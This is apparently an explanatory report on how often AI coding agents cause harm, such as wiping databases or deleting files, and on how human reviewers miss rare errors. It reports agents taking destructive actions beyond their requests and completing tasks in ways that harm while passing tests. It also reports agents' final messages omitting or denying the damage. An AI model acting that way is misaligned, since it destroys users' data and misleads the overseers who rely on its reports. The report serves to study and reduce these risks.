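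The researchers ran five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek three times in each version. The models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of sessions without it.

Wang and colleagues designed the matched versions so that even a reckless agent couldn't cause the reported harm in them. The 1% figure is good evidence that the hazard caused the harm, but it doesn't mean that 99% of ordinary sessions are safe, because an ordinary session may contain some other hazard.

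Harm rates also varied widely across the 108 rebuilt versions. All five models caused harm in 18 of them, none did in 51, and some but not all did in the other 39. Differences between the versions explained 75% of the variance in harm rates, while differences between the models explained only 2%. An agent's chance of causing harm at a given hazard can therefore be far above or below the 25% average.

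The researchers found a similar result when they returned to the first harmful step of 208 sessions and had the same model choose again five times. Only 14 of the harmful choices were slips that the model seldom repeated. Most of the harm came from rare cases on which the model often fails, and staged tests can find errors of this kind.

Commercial products took destructive actions less often than these averages suggest. Wang and colleagues ran OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code through ten rebuilt incidents, three times each, with approval prompts turned off. In the rebuilt Replit incident, both products asked for permission before making changes. Each product caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, and all six harmful sessions came from the same incident. In that incident, the agent copies files that are only placeholders for contents stored in Apple's iCloud. The copies pass the check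 the user asked for, so the agent deletes the originals and the contents are lost.

#### Why the agents missed the hazard

In 64 of 164 harmful sessions involving two of the models, the agent had read tool output that showed the hazard but never called it a danger before acting.

The researchers tried to reduce harm in the incidents that each model repeated most, where the harm rate was 85% to 98%. After each tool output, they added a note that named the hazard and its consequence, such as a warning that the tests would wipe the production database. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions (2.5%), and the other models in at most 62%. When the note named the hazard but not its consequence, the harm rate was 58% to 82%. When it repeated the user's rule, the rate was 67% to 80%, which suggests that a firm can't rely on instructions to protect its database.

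A warning works only if someone already knows about the hazard, and by then it is usually better to remove the hazard. Restricting permissions requires less foresight. If the agent has no password for the production database, it can't delete the records, even for a reason nobody has thought of.

Wang and colleagues also tried asking a simulated user to confirm actions. No model caused harm under this rule, but GPT-5.6-luna completed only 7 of 27 tasks (26%), compared with 40% without any defence. The simulated user approved only what the task called for, and a busy person may be less strict.

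### Harm in tasks that the agent completes

An agent can do everything the user asked and still destroy something, which *VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls harmful success. In one of its tasks, the agent writes a script that appends one file to another. The user wants to run the script repeatedly without adding the same text twice. One agent solved this by emptying the source file after copying it. The merged file was correct, so an ordinary test of the result would pass.

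The benchmark has 150 such tasks, each with one test for the requested result and another for a particular kind of harm. Both tests are ordinary code that the agents can't see.

| Agent | Completed the task | Completed it with harm | Completed it without harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
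| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |
| Average | 95.1% | 58.2% | 37.0% |

Of the four agents, Claude Opus 4.8 completed the most tasks but had the lowest rate of completing them without harm. A firm that chose an agent by task completion alone would have picked the most destructive one.

The 58% is high largely because of how Chen and colleagues created and selected the tasks. They started with 200 ordinary programming tasks and had a language model make small changes to the instructions, leaving something unsaid or giving the agent more discretion. The model made up to five attempts, stopping once a weaker agent both completed the task and caused harm. This search produced 1,046 tasks, and the researchers kept the 150 that language-model judges rated highest. The first attempt at changing a task produced harm in only 16% or 21% of cases, depending on which model wrote the changes. Even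 those first changes were meant to elicit harm, and real users seldom write instructions with that aim.

Human reviewers judged 21 of 25 sampled benchmark tasks valid, meaning that the request was realistic, the harm was outside what the user would expect and the test detected it correctly. Roughly one task in six may be unsound. The tests for harm also miss some damage, because they check for only one kind per task and only in the final state of the files. The benchmark shows convincingly that passing a task's own tests is poor evidence that nothing else went wrong.

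#### The same agents on two kinds of task

How often an agent deletes files also depends heavily on what it is doing. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built about 7,400 tasks from 115 real software projects and measured 11 kinds of misbehaviour, including deleting a file without being asked. On coding tasks, every agent they tested made such deletions in at most 0.5% of cases. On file-management tasks, two open-source agents, smolagents and OpenHands, made them in 8% to 24% of cases, depending on the agent and the model.

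The file-management tasks give agents more opportunity to delete the wrong thing. In one, the agent must find and remove a file that doesn't belong in a folder, so a wrong guess counts as an unrequested deletion. Smolagents running GPT-5 made unrequested deletions in none of the code-writing tasks and 24% of the file-management tasks.

These results come from models released in 2025, and newer ones may do better. An unrequested deletion needn't be severe, since programmers usually keep earlier versions of their files and can restore them. The study therefore gives conditional error rates for two classes of action but little information about how much harm the errors cause.

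### Counting what users report

User complaints complement staged tests because they come from real work. For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) searched 16,586 issues users posted on GitHub, a code-sharing site, about 13 language models and coding tools. Three language models narrowed these to 789, and human readers confirmed 547 as safety failures. Of these, 134 involved destructive operations and 170 led to data loss. More than 65% arose while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up and configuring software. In one case, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code that had taken 23 days to produce.

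The confirmed failures make up 3.3% of the issues, which is a share of complaints rather than of sessions. Calculating an error rate would require the total number of sessions, including the uneventful ones that nobody reports.

Some failures also never lead to complaints. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a developer whose agent set up a needlessly expensive cloud database, which he discovered six months later when he received a $2,400 bill. Wang and colleagues found that the final message from Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. A user who trusts that message may have nothing to report until they need the missing records.

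Trends in incident reports are just as hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues' catalogue lists 13 incidents that involved no attacker from 2025 and 77 from the first ten months of 2026. Agents may have become more dangerous, but people also used them far more. Anthropic says the number of people using Claude Code doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Press coverage of the early accidents probably also made later ones more likely to be reported.

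### From a test result to an everyday rate

For a single hazard, the everyday rate of incidents is

incidents per run = h × e

where h is the share of runs in which the agent meets the hazard and e is the conditional error rate, the share of those runs that end in harm. For several hazards, the products add up, provided that each run meets at most one of them.

Suppose an agent meets a hazard in 1 of every 1,000 runs and causes harm in 25% of those. In 10,000 runs, it would meet the hazard ten times and cause 2.5 incidents on average. At the lowest and highest harm rates among the five models, 18% and 33%, the average would be 1.8 and 3.3 incidents. If the harm rate stays at 25% but the hazard occurs in 1 of every 100 runs, the average rises to 25 incidents, and at 1 in 10,000 it falls to 0.25. Uncertainty about how common hazards are therefore affects the estimate much more than the differences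 between these models do.

The experiments measure e, the error rate when a hazard is present, so they can't be used to estimate h, how often hazards occur. Their averages also weight every rebuilt incident equally, although some hazards must be far more common than others. Because the incidents come from accident reports, hazards that agents usually notice are probably underrepresented. Including them would raise the estimated frequency of hazards and lower the average error rate.

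An average across companies can also mislead any one of them, because a hazard is often part of a company's setup and remains until someone removes it. If 1,000 companies run an agent equally often, and one company's agent runs tests in every session that can wipe its production database, the hazard appears in 1 of 1,000 runs overall. The other 999 companies face no risk from this hazard, while that company will lose its data after four runs on average if its agent errs in 25% of the runs where the hazard appears.

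#### What is known about the missing factor

The closest large-scale evidence is Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, though users presumably wanted most of these actions. At that rate, a run of 100 calls would include 0.8 irreversible ones on average.

The estimate can also miss hazards. In the Replit reconstruction, the agent wipes the records by running the project's tests. Running tests looks like one of the safest things an agent can do, so someone who saw only that call would have little reason to mark it as irreversible. A count of irreversible actions can therefore omit a command that destroys a database, even if it includes thousands of harmless emails.

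In Anthropic's study, about 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Wang and colleagues ran their agents without real supervision, so harm in everyday use should be less frequent than h × e, to the extent that these people and safeguards catch mistakes.

Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. In Claude Code, new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a change from approving every action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is a reasonable way to supervise a long series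 of edits, but it offers little protection against a deletion that takes a few seconds.

#### How a firm could measure its own rate

The firm can estimate its own accident rate without waiting for accidents. It can search the logs for runs in which the agent used a database that the live site also uses, whether or not anything went wrong. If it finds ten such runs in 10,000, the 95% interval for how often the situation arises is about 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000 runs. It can then stage the same situation 100 times on a copy. If 25 of those runs end in harm, the 95% interval for the error rate in that situation is about 17% to 35%.

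Multiplying the two estimates gives 2.5 incidents per 10,000 runs. To estimate that rate about as precisely by counting incidents, the firm would need tens of thousands of runs and would lose its records several times. This calculation covers only hazards the firm has identified, so the firm's total risk is at least this high.

### Whether newer models are more reliable

If newer models made fewer mistakes of every kind, their error rate on hazards would also fall. Rabanser and colleagues examined a version of this idea by measuring reliability separately from accuracy, with twelve measures in four groups.

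| Group | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task give the same result, take similar actions and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy drops when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the breaches are |

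Consistency of results, for example, is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at the task. An agent that succeeds every time scores 1, one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because its results never vary. The measure shows whether a user can rely on getting the same outcome again, and it has to be read together with accuracy.

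The overall score averages only the first three groups, and Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a condition that an agent has to meet. Including safety in the average could raise the score of an agent that sometimes does severe harm. Suppose an agent scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9 on the first three groups, for an average of 0.83, and breaks a rule with the highest severity in 1% of its tasks. Its safety score is 0.99, so adding safety as a fourth equal part would raise its average to 0.87.

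The study tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with five runs of every task. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on 26 customer-service tasks and very small gains on 165 general-assistant tasks. Recent models still gave different results when a task was repeated or reworded. Their stated confidence had moved closer to their actual accuracy on average, but on the general-assistant tasks it was no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

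Destructive actions may still have become less common. On the customer-service tasks, where an agent can issue refunds and cancel bookings, the most recent models broke far fewer rules than older ones, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common kind of breach. But running 26 tasks five times each gives only 130 runs, too few to reliably detect a severe breach that occurs once in 1,000 runs. A language model also judged the breaches, and neither set of tasks resembles maintaining a company's software.

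Newer models appear to cause harm somewhat less often in tests of coding hazards. Wang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 63 of their rebuilt versions, and it caused harm in 12% of sessions with the hazard (95% interval 9% to 18%). The five earlier models had caused harm in 15% to 35% of sessions on the same versions. Because the interval includes 15%, the difference between Sonnet 5.5 and the best earlier model could be due to chance. Sonnet 5.5 avoided the iCloud placeholder accident, which Codex CLI and Claude Code had repeated every time with older models. In the harmful-success tasks, Claude Opus 5 also caused harm less often than Claude Opus 4.8.

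Results from older and weaker models support the same conclusion. In 23 of the 51 rebuilt versions where none of the five models caused harm, an older or weaker model did, without any change to the test. In one of these, a small model called Llama-3.1-8B repeated a mistaken transfer of $441,000 from a digital wallet.

A safer model can still cause more incidents if people give it more dangerous work. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile length of Claude Code turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Longer runs give an agent more chances to encounter a hazard. If 10 of 10,000 runs involved a hazard and the agent made a destructive error in 25% of those, there would be 2.5 incidents. If the error rate fell to 12% but the number of runs with a hazard tripled to 30, there would be 3.6.

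## Why human reviewers miss rare errors

The firm could help protect its database by having an engineer check each change before the agent makes it. How well this works depends on the engineer's miss rate, the share of the agent's errors that the engineer fails to catch. Miss rates tend to rise as errors become rarer.

### What a reviewer adds

An error gets through review only if the model makes it and the reviewer then misses it. If p is the model's error rate and m is the reviewer's miss rate,

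residual error rate = p × m

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, write this as p(1 − q), where q is the probability that the reviewer catches an error. The firm's agent gets 5% of database changes wrong, so an engineer who misses 20% of these errors would lower the rate to 1%. The expected cost would fall from $50,000 a month to $10,000. (This assumes that the engineer never turns a correct change into a wrong one.)

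The formula needs the miss rate on the errors that this model actually makes. A miss rate measured on other errors works only if the model's errors are no harder to spot, and often they are harder. Suppose the agent and the engineer both do badly on changes that involve the shared test database:

| Kind of change | Share of changes | Agent's error rate | Engineer's miss rate | Errors that get through, as a share of all changes |
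|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 1% | 10% | 0.09% |
| Involves the shared test database | 10% | 41% | 90% | 3.69% |
| All | 100% | 5% | 18% | 3.78% |

The engineer would miss 18% of errors in a test that spread them evenly over the firm's work. Multiplying that by the agent's 5% error rate gives a residual error rate of 0.9%, but the true rate is more than four times as high. The engineer misses 76% of the errors the agent actually makes, because most of them depend on a fact that neither the agent nor the engineer can see in the command.

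A second engineer helps only if the two tend to miss different errors. If each independently misses 20% of errors, only 4% get past both. *Errors in visual search* found that people's misses were almost entirely random when the target was clearly visible, so a second look should catch many of them. When targets were hard to see, people were more likely to miss the same ones every time. Similarly, two engineers who don't know that the live site uses the test database would probably both miss an error that depends on that fact.

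### The prevalence effect

Psychologists have studied rare targets mostly in visual search, where people look for something in a picture. The prevalence of a target is the share of pictures that contain it, and laboratory experiments traditionally set it at about 50%. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, examined search at the much lower prevalences that baggage screeners and radiologists face. People looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs on a noisy background. The miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when prevalence fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. That paper also lists replications with letters, road hazards, baggage images, mammograms and skin lesions.

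The effect also appears among professionals at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising a planted case. They missed 30% of the planted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six, and seven were found by all six.

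The comparison does not isolate the effect of prevalence, because the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was an experiment and that their answers would not affect any patient. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made the radiologists less careful in the laboratory, which would hide the effect. The 30% is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 18% to 45%, because only one radiologist read each case in the clinic.

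People who often find targets can still miss a kind that rarely appears. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. An engineer who regularly catches misnamed columns may therefore overlook a command that would wipe a table, though nobody has shown that the game's figures apply to reading code.

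### Why rarity raises the miss rate

When targets are rare, people miss more of them mostly because they demand more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, describes this as a consistent finding of earlier research. People can still tell targets from other objects about as well as when targets are common, but they say "absent" more readily and give fewer false alarms.

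This is a sensible response if a miss and a false alarm cost the same. In signal detection theory, the standard account of such decisions, the best policy is to report a target when the evidence is at least K times as likely with a target as without one, where

K = [(1 − prevalence) / prevalence] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, K is 1 at 50% prevalence and 99 at 1%. If the evidence is normally distributed and a target raises its average by three standard deviations, the policy that makes the fewest errors misses 7% of targets at 50% prevalence and 51% at 1%. Wolfe's searchers also missed more targets at the lower prevalence, but the increase was smaller.

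In high-stakes work, missing an error costs far more than a false alarm. If missing a bad database change costs the firm $50,000, holding up a good one costs $100, and 5% of changes are bad, then K is only 0.038, so the engineer should stop a change on quite weak suspicion. But an engineer who has reviewed thousands of harmless edits has learned that suspicions usually come to nothing, and will probably demand much stronger evidence.

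People also stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing, and their attention drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured mind wandering in 60 people who searched for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

Feedback can strengthen the effect by teaching people that targets are rare. In a road-hazard experiment that Caruso and colleagues describe, the effect appeared only when people learned after each trial whether they were right. Reviewers of a reliable agent get similar feedback whenever they approve a change and nothing goes wrong.

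#### What has reduced the effect

Wolfe's group tried seven changes to the task, including pairing searchers and forcing them to respond more slowly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one change helped people find more of the rare targets. That change added short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, between long stretches of ordinary searching without feedback. The bursts also increased false alarms.

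Some misses in simple experiments are slips by people who have got used to pressing the "absent" key. Letting people correct their last answer can eliminate the increase in misses for rare targets in these experiments, but it failed to do so with realistic X-ray images of luggage.

Rewards help somewhat. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that dividing rewards unequally among targets made people faster and more accurate at detecting the rare ones, but prevalence still influenced them more than reward did. False feedback can have a larger effect. In a mammography experiment described by Caruso and colleagues, feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them so ready to report cancer that the usual prevalence effect reversed. But an employer could hardly keep deceiving its reviewers this way, and reviewers who report errors too readily delay a lot of good work.

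### Watching a machine, and losing practice

Radiologists can miss rare abnormalities even though a mammogram stays on the screen until they have finished with it. Vigilance research finds that people also often miss rare signals that come and go, such as a blip on a radar screen, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes. Reviewing a proposed database change is closer to reading a mammogram. Watching an agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong, as experienced Claude Code users increasingly do, is closer to watching radar.

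The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation makes the human part of the work harder. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including situations nobody foresaw. The operator also has to monitor a machine that the company installed because it does the job better than a person. Skills fade without use, so operators who seldom run the process by hand are out of practice when they have to take over. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

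Her examples came from industrial process control and flying, but the argument fits the firm well. Its engineers now make 20 database changes a month and know which systems share data. After two years of approving the agent's changes instead, they may know this less well, and their miss rate could rise even as the agent improves. The firm could have them make a few of the changes themselves, but this would take up some of the time the agent saves.

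### How a model's advice changes judgment

Seeing the model's answer first may change how a reviewer judges a case. *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) tested this at Ohio State University with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant assessed ten historical cases and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. They worked without AI, with a predicted probability of an emergency, with AI annotations on the patient's data, or with both.

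The researchers scored how well the ratings separated emergencies from other cases. Their article *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants who saw AI predictions did 53% to 67% better than when working unaided if the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse if they were most misleading. A score 100% worse means the ratings no longer separated the two groups at all, and anything beyond that means participants worried more about the safe patients than about the emergencies.

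The algorithm did badly on some cases that the nurses handled easily without it, so the two should have been able to correct each other. Instead, its misleading predictions led participants to make the same mistakes. Annotations that didn't support a wrong prediction hardly helped. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Mike Rayo said that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed them. A reviewer's unaided skill is therefore a poor guide to m in the residual error rate, and a firm has to measure m while reviewers can see the model's answer.

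Most participants were students, and the researchers chose cases to cover good, mediocre and poor predictions, so the results don't show how often such failures happen in a hospital. But they do show how an average can hide these failures. If the AI helped by 60% when right and hurt by 108% when wrong, using it would help on average as long as fewer than about 36% of its predictions were wrong, however severe the harm in those cases.

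People rely less on a tool that they have seen fail. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), a study from Stanford and Microsoft Research, Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively.

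A participant who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen would value each chance at 45, 35 or 25 cents, depending on that rate. Bids fell by only 6 cents as that value fell from 45 to 25. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so doubts about their own ability may explain part of the difference. Whether the tool failed on easy or hard diagrams did not significantly affect the bids.

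All three error rates are far above the rare-error range. At the 0.5% error rate of the firm's ordinary edits, about 95% of people who watched ten attempts would see no error to react to. The experiment also measured willingness to use the tool, and someone reluctant to use it may still be poor at spotting its mistakes.

### Paying someone to stay attentive

Reviewers also have less reason to make the effort to stay attentive when the model is nearly always right. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

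Suppose that checking a database change properly costs the engineer $100 worth of effort and catches 80% of errors. Nobody can see whether the engineer really checked, so the firm pays a reward R for each change that turns out right. Checking raises the chance of earning the reward from 95% to 99%, or by p × q. It is worth the engineer's while only if

R × p × q > $100

so R must exceed $2,500. If the agent improves and its error rate drops to 0.5%, R must exceed $25,000.

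At an error rate of 5%, careful checking prevents an average loss of $2,000 per change for $100 of effort, so the firm should want it. But the rewards would cost about $2,475 per change, more than the loss prevented, so the firm would be better off without them. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, companies in this position may rationally delay adopting AI, accept its occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

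Yin and colleagues prove a more general version. If pay rises linearly with accuracy, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p. The required payment also grows under more elaborate schemes based on accuracy, although for workers who are indifferent to risk the proven minimum grows only with the logarithm of 1/p.

These results assume that pay is never negative and depends only on whether the final output is right, so they don't cover a bounty for each error caught. A bounty of $2,500 would pay out on 4% of changes and cost the firm an average of $100 per change. But payouts become larger and rarer as the agent improves, so a reviewer might go years without one. The firm would also have to confirm that each reported error was real.

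In the model, reviewers work only for pay, while many real reviewers care about their work or fear blame. But inattention isn't always a choice. The radiologists in the clinic believed they were reading real patients' mammograms and still missed more cancers than in the laboratory. Morey and colleagues likewise say a lack of effort doesn't explain their results. Better incentives may therefore solve only part of the problem.

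### Measures that keep reviewers attentive

#### Planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in the work being reviewed and paying the reviewer a bonus for each one caught. If the firm planted errors in 10% of the changes, a bonus just above $1,250 would make careful checking worthwhile (10% × 80% × $1,250 = $100). The bonuses would cost about $100 per change however reliable the agent became. The reviewer mustn't be able to recognise a planted error without checking for it, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real model mistakes that someone has corrected.

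In the experiments, a method that combined planted errors with a better choice of which items to label cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by about 70% on protein data and 80% on survey data. The reviewers were mathematical models that responded to the bonus exactly as the theory assumes. But with human reviewers, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

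Real bonuses can also have side effects. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that bonuses that varied with the situation improved the joint performance of people and AI, but people had a higher mental load and completed fewer tasks. The bonuses could also make people rely less on the AI when it was clearly better than they were.

Planted errors are still useful for measuring a reviewer's miss rate, which otherwise goes unseen until an accident happens. Evans and colleagues suggest making their method a routine audit. The firm would have to block the planted changes from running, just as the hospital kept the planted mammograms out of its official records. At two planted errors a month, the firm would need ten months to plant 20. If the engineers missed six of them, the 95% interval for their miss rate would still run from about 12% to 54%.

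#### Review limited to flagged actions

If an automatic check selects the changes most likely to be wrong, reviewers see fewer changes, and a larger share of them contain errors. Suppose a check flags 80% of bad database changes and 10% of good ones. Engineers would review about 14% of all changes, and about 30% of those would be wrong. If the engineers' miss rate then fell from 30% to 12%, as the radiologists' did in the laboratory, about 1.5% of all changes would be bad ones that got through. The same share would get through if engineers reviewed every change with a 30% miss rate, but using the check would take them a fraction of the time.

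The miss rates in this calculation come from mammography, and nobody seems to have measured how much flagging improves the review of an agent's actions. Flagging also fails when the check and the agent miss the same hazard, because the reviewer never sees the change. Knowledge at Wharton makes a related argument that oversight takes less effort when AI is predictably weak at certain tasks, since people then know where to look. The firm can apply this without a detector by reviewing every database change and few ordinary edits.

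#### Cheaper checking

Tools can also reduce the effort of a proper check. If a script compared the customer records before and after a trial run, and this cut the cost of checking from $100 to $10, the reward needed in the contracting example would fall from $2,500 to $250. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends review tools that make it easy to challenge the agent's work. She also warns that a rejection may be recorded without stopping the action, so the reviewer's decision has to control whether the command can run.

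The nurses' experience suggests that such tools should show what an action will do instead of explaining why the model chose it. *Errors in visual search* offers some support, since a simple intervention to draw attention to hard-to-see targets reduced the number people repeatedly missed. There appear to be no direct measurements of how such tools affect the miss rate in code review.

### Agents that work for hours

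Nearly all these experiments showed people one picture, prediction or diagram at a time. Anthis and colleagues say it is unclear how far findings from older, simpler tools apply to agents that people work with repeatedly and that change whole documents or codebases. Very little research has tested how well people oversee an agent during runs that last hours.

In such runs, harm may come from a series of steps that each look reasonable, and the reviewer may see only a short summary of the changes at the end. Jarmak describes a reviewer who sees a small set of code changes, all passing their tests, and cannot tell whether it includes the agent's riskiest decisions. The agent's report may also leave out the damage, as Gemini 3.5 Flash's often did in the rebuilt accidents.

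Researchers could use the rebuilt accidents to test how often human reviewers miss rare errors. Engineers would supervise an agent through a day of ordinary work. At some point, the researchers would introduce a shared test database on a copy of the system, then count how often the engineers stop the agent before it wipes the records.

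## Weighing the expected cost of errors against the time saved

Once the firm has estimated how often its agent gets each kind of action wrong, it has to decide which actions to give the agent. Engineers also make mistakes, and their time costs money, so a 5% error rate on database changes isn't necessarily too high.

### The break-even rule

When a person performs an action, the firm pays for the person's time and, on average, for p_human × L of damage, where p_human is the person's error rate on that class of action and L is the severity of an error. When a model performs it, the firm pays to run the model and suffers p_model × L of damage on average. If S is the cost of the person's time minus the cost of running the model, automating is cheaper when

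S > (p_model − p_human) × L

Dividing by L gives the highest error rate at which automating still pays:

break-even error rate = p_human + S/L

The formula should include the human error rate because the firm would suffer those errors without automation. That rate can be high, as Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* points out about tests that compare AI systems with people. In one such study, people succeeded at nearly all four-second tasks but only about half of one-hour tasks. If the model makes fewer errors than the person, automating can be worthwhile even when it saves no time.

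The extra error rate that the time saved can offset, S/L, shrinks as errors become more severe. If the model saves $90 per case, its error rate can exceed the person's by 9 percentage points when an error costs $1,000, but by only 0.009 points when an error costs $1 million. When errors are very severe, the model has to be about as reliable as the person, however fast it is.

The formula assumes that the agent's errors cost as much as the engineer's. Suppose a bad database change costs $100,000 on average when the agent makes it and $50,000 when an engineer does, because the agent sometimes deletes the backups too. The agent's break-even error rate is then lower than the engineer's error rate.

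### The firm's two decisions

Suppose an engineer costs the firm $90 an hour and the agent costs almost nothing to run.

| | Ordinary edit | Database change |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's time saved | 10 minutes | 1 hour |
| Saving | $15 | $90 |
| Severity | $100 | $50,000 |
| Engineer's error rate | Unknown | 1% |
| Break-even error rate | At least 15% | 1.18% |
| Agent's error rate | 0.5% | 5% |

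Using the agent for an ordinary edit saves $15, and its errors would add at most $0.50 in costs even if engineers never made mistakes, so the agent should do these edits. Using it for a database change saves $90, but its extra errors cost $2,000 on average (4% of $50,000), so engineers should keep making these changes.

A firm gains at least $144,700 a month by using the agent for ordinary edits and loses $38,200 by using it for database changes. If the firm made a single decision for all 10,000 actions, it could easily miss the loss, because using the agent for everything would still leave it about $106,500 better off.

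The engineers' 1% error rate is hard to measure. If the firm's records show two errors in a year's 240 changes, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1% to 3.0%, so the break-even rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to about 3.2%. The agent's 5% error rate is above that whole range, but a rate of 1.5% would fall inside it, and the firm couldn't tell from its records whether such an agent would break even.

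The firm would need about 254 trials without an error to show, by the rule of three, that a better agent's error rate is below 1.18%. At 20 changes a month, that would take about 13 months, though staged trials on a copy of the database would be quicker. Many good agents would also fail this test. An agent with an error rate of 0.5%, less than half the break-even rate, has only a 28% chance of passing.

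#### Adding a review

An engineer could instead spend 15 minutes reviewing each of the agent's database changes. This costs $22.50 per change and leaves a saving of $67.50, so at most 1.135% of the changes can still be wrong after review. Since the agent gets 5% wrong, the engineer has to miss fewer than about 23% of those errors. This ignores the cost of redoing rejected changes. If an engineer redoes them by hand, taking an hour each and making the usual 1% of errors, the limit drops to about 22%.

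The radiologists would have met this limit in the laboratory, where they missed 12% of cancers, but not in the clinic, where they missed 30%. If the firm planted 13 errors and its engineers caught all of them, the upper bound on their miss rate would be about 21%, just low enough to meet the limit.

A more thorough review isn't necessarily better value. The $100 check from the contracting example catches 80% of errors but costs $10 more than the hour the agent saves is worth. It could be worthwhile only if the agent and reviewer together made fewer errors than an engineer working alone. They would get 1% of changes wrong, the same as the engineer, so each change would lose $10 even before the cost of any redoing. The same check would be worthwhile if a script cut its cost to $10.

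### How much a rare task can speed up the whole

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl described a limit on how much faster a program can run when only part of it speeds up. The same law applies to work done in sequence. If a share f of the total time goes to one task, and that task becomes s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If engineers did everything by hand, ordinary edits would take about 1,663 hours a month and database changes 20 hours, or 1.2% of the total. Even if database changes took no time, the work overall would be only 1.012 times as fast.

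The law also implies that leaving rare tasks to people limits the overall speed-up. Even if ordinary edits took no time, the work could be at most 84 times as fast while engineers still made the database changes. Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century full automation* raises this possibility for the economy as a whole. If AI systems could propose and run experiments but couldn't get regulatory clearance for them, the 1% of work that they can't do quickly might hold back the rest. If that 1% stayed at its old speed, the work as a whole could be at most 100 times as fast.

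The firm loses only the 20 hours, worth $1,800 a month, if the agent can carry on with other edits while an engineer changes the database. It loses more if every release has to wait for the change.

#### The cost of getting ready

The firm also has to recover the cost of preparing the agent for database changes out of the $1,800. Suppose writing tests and restricting permissions takes 200 hours, which costs $18,000, and an engineer spends half an hour staging and checking each of the 254 trials, which costs $11,430 in all. If the agent were exactly as reliable as the engineers, the firm would need about 16 months to recover the $29,430. A firm with 20,000 changes a month would recover it in about half a day.

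Some of that cost recurs. If the vendor replaced the underlying model twice a year and the firm repeated its trials each time, the retesting would cost $22,860 a year, more than the $21,600 that the agent saved.

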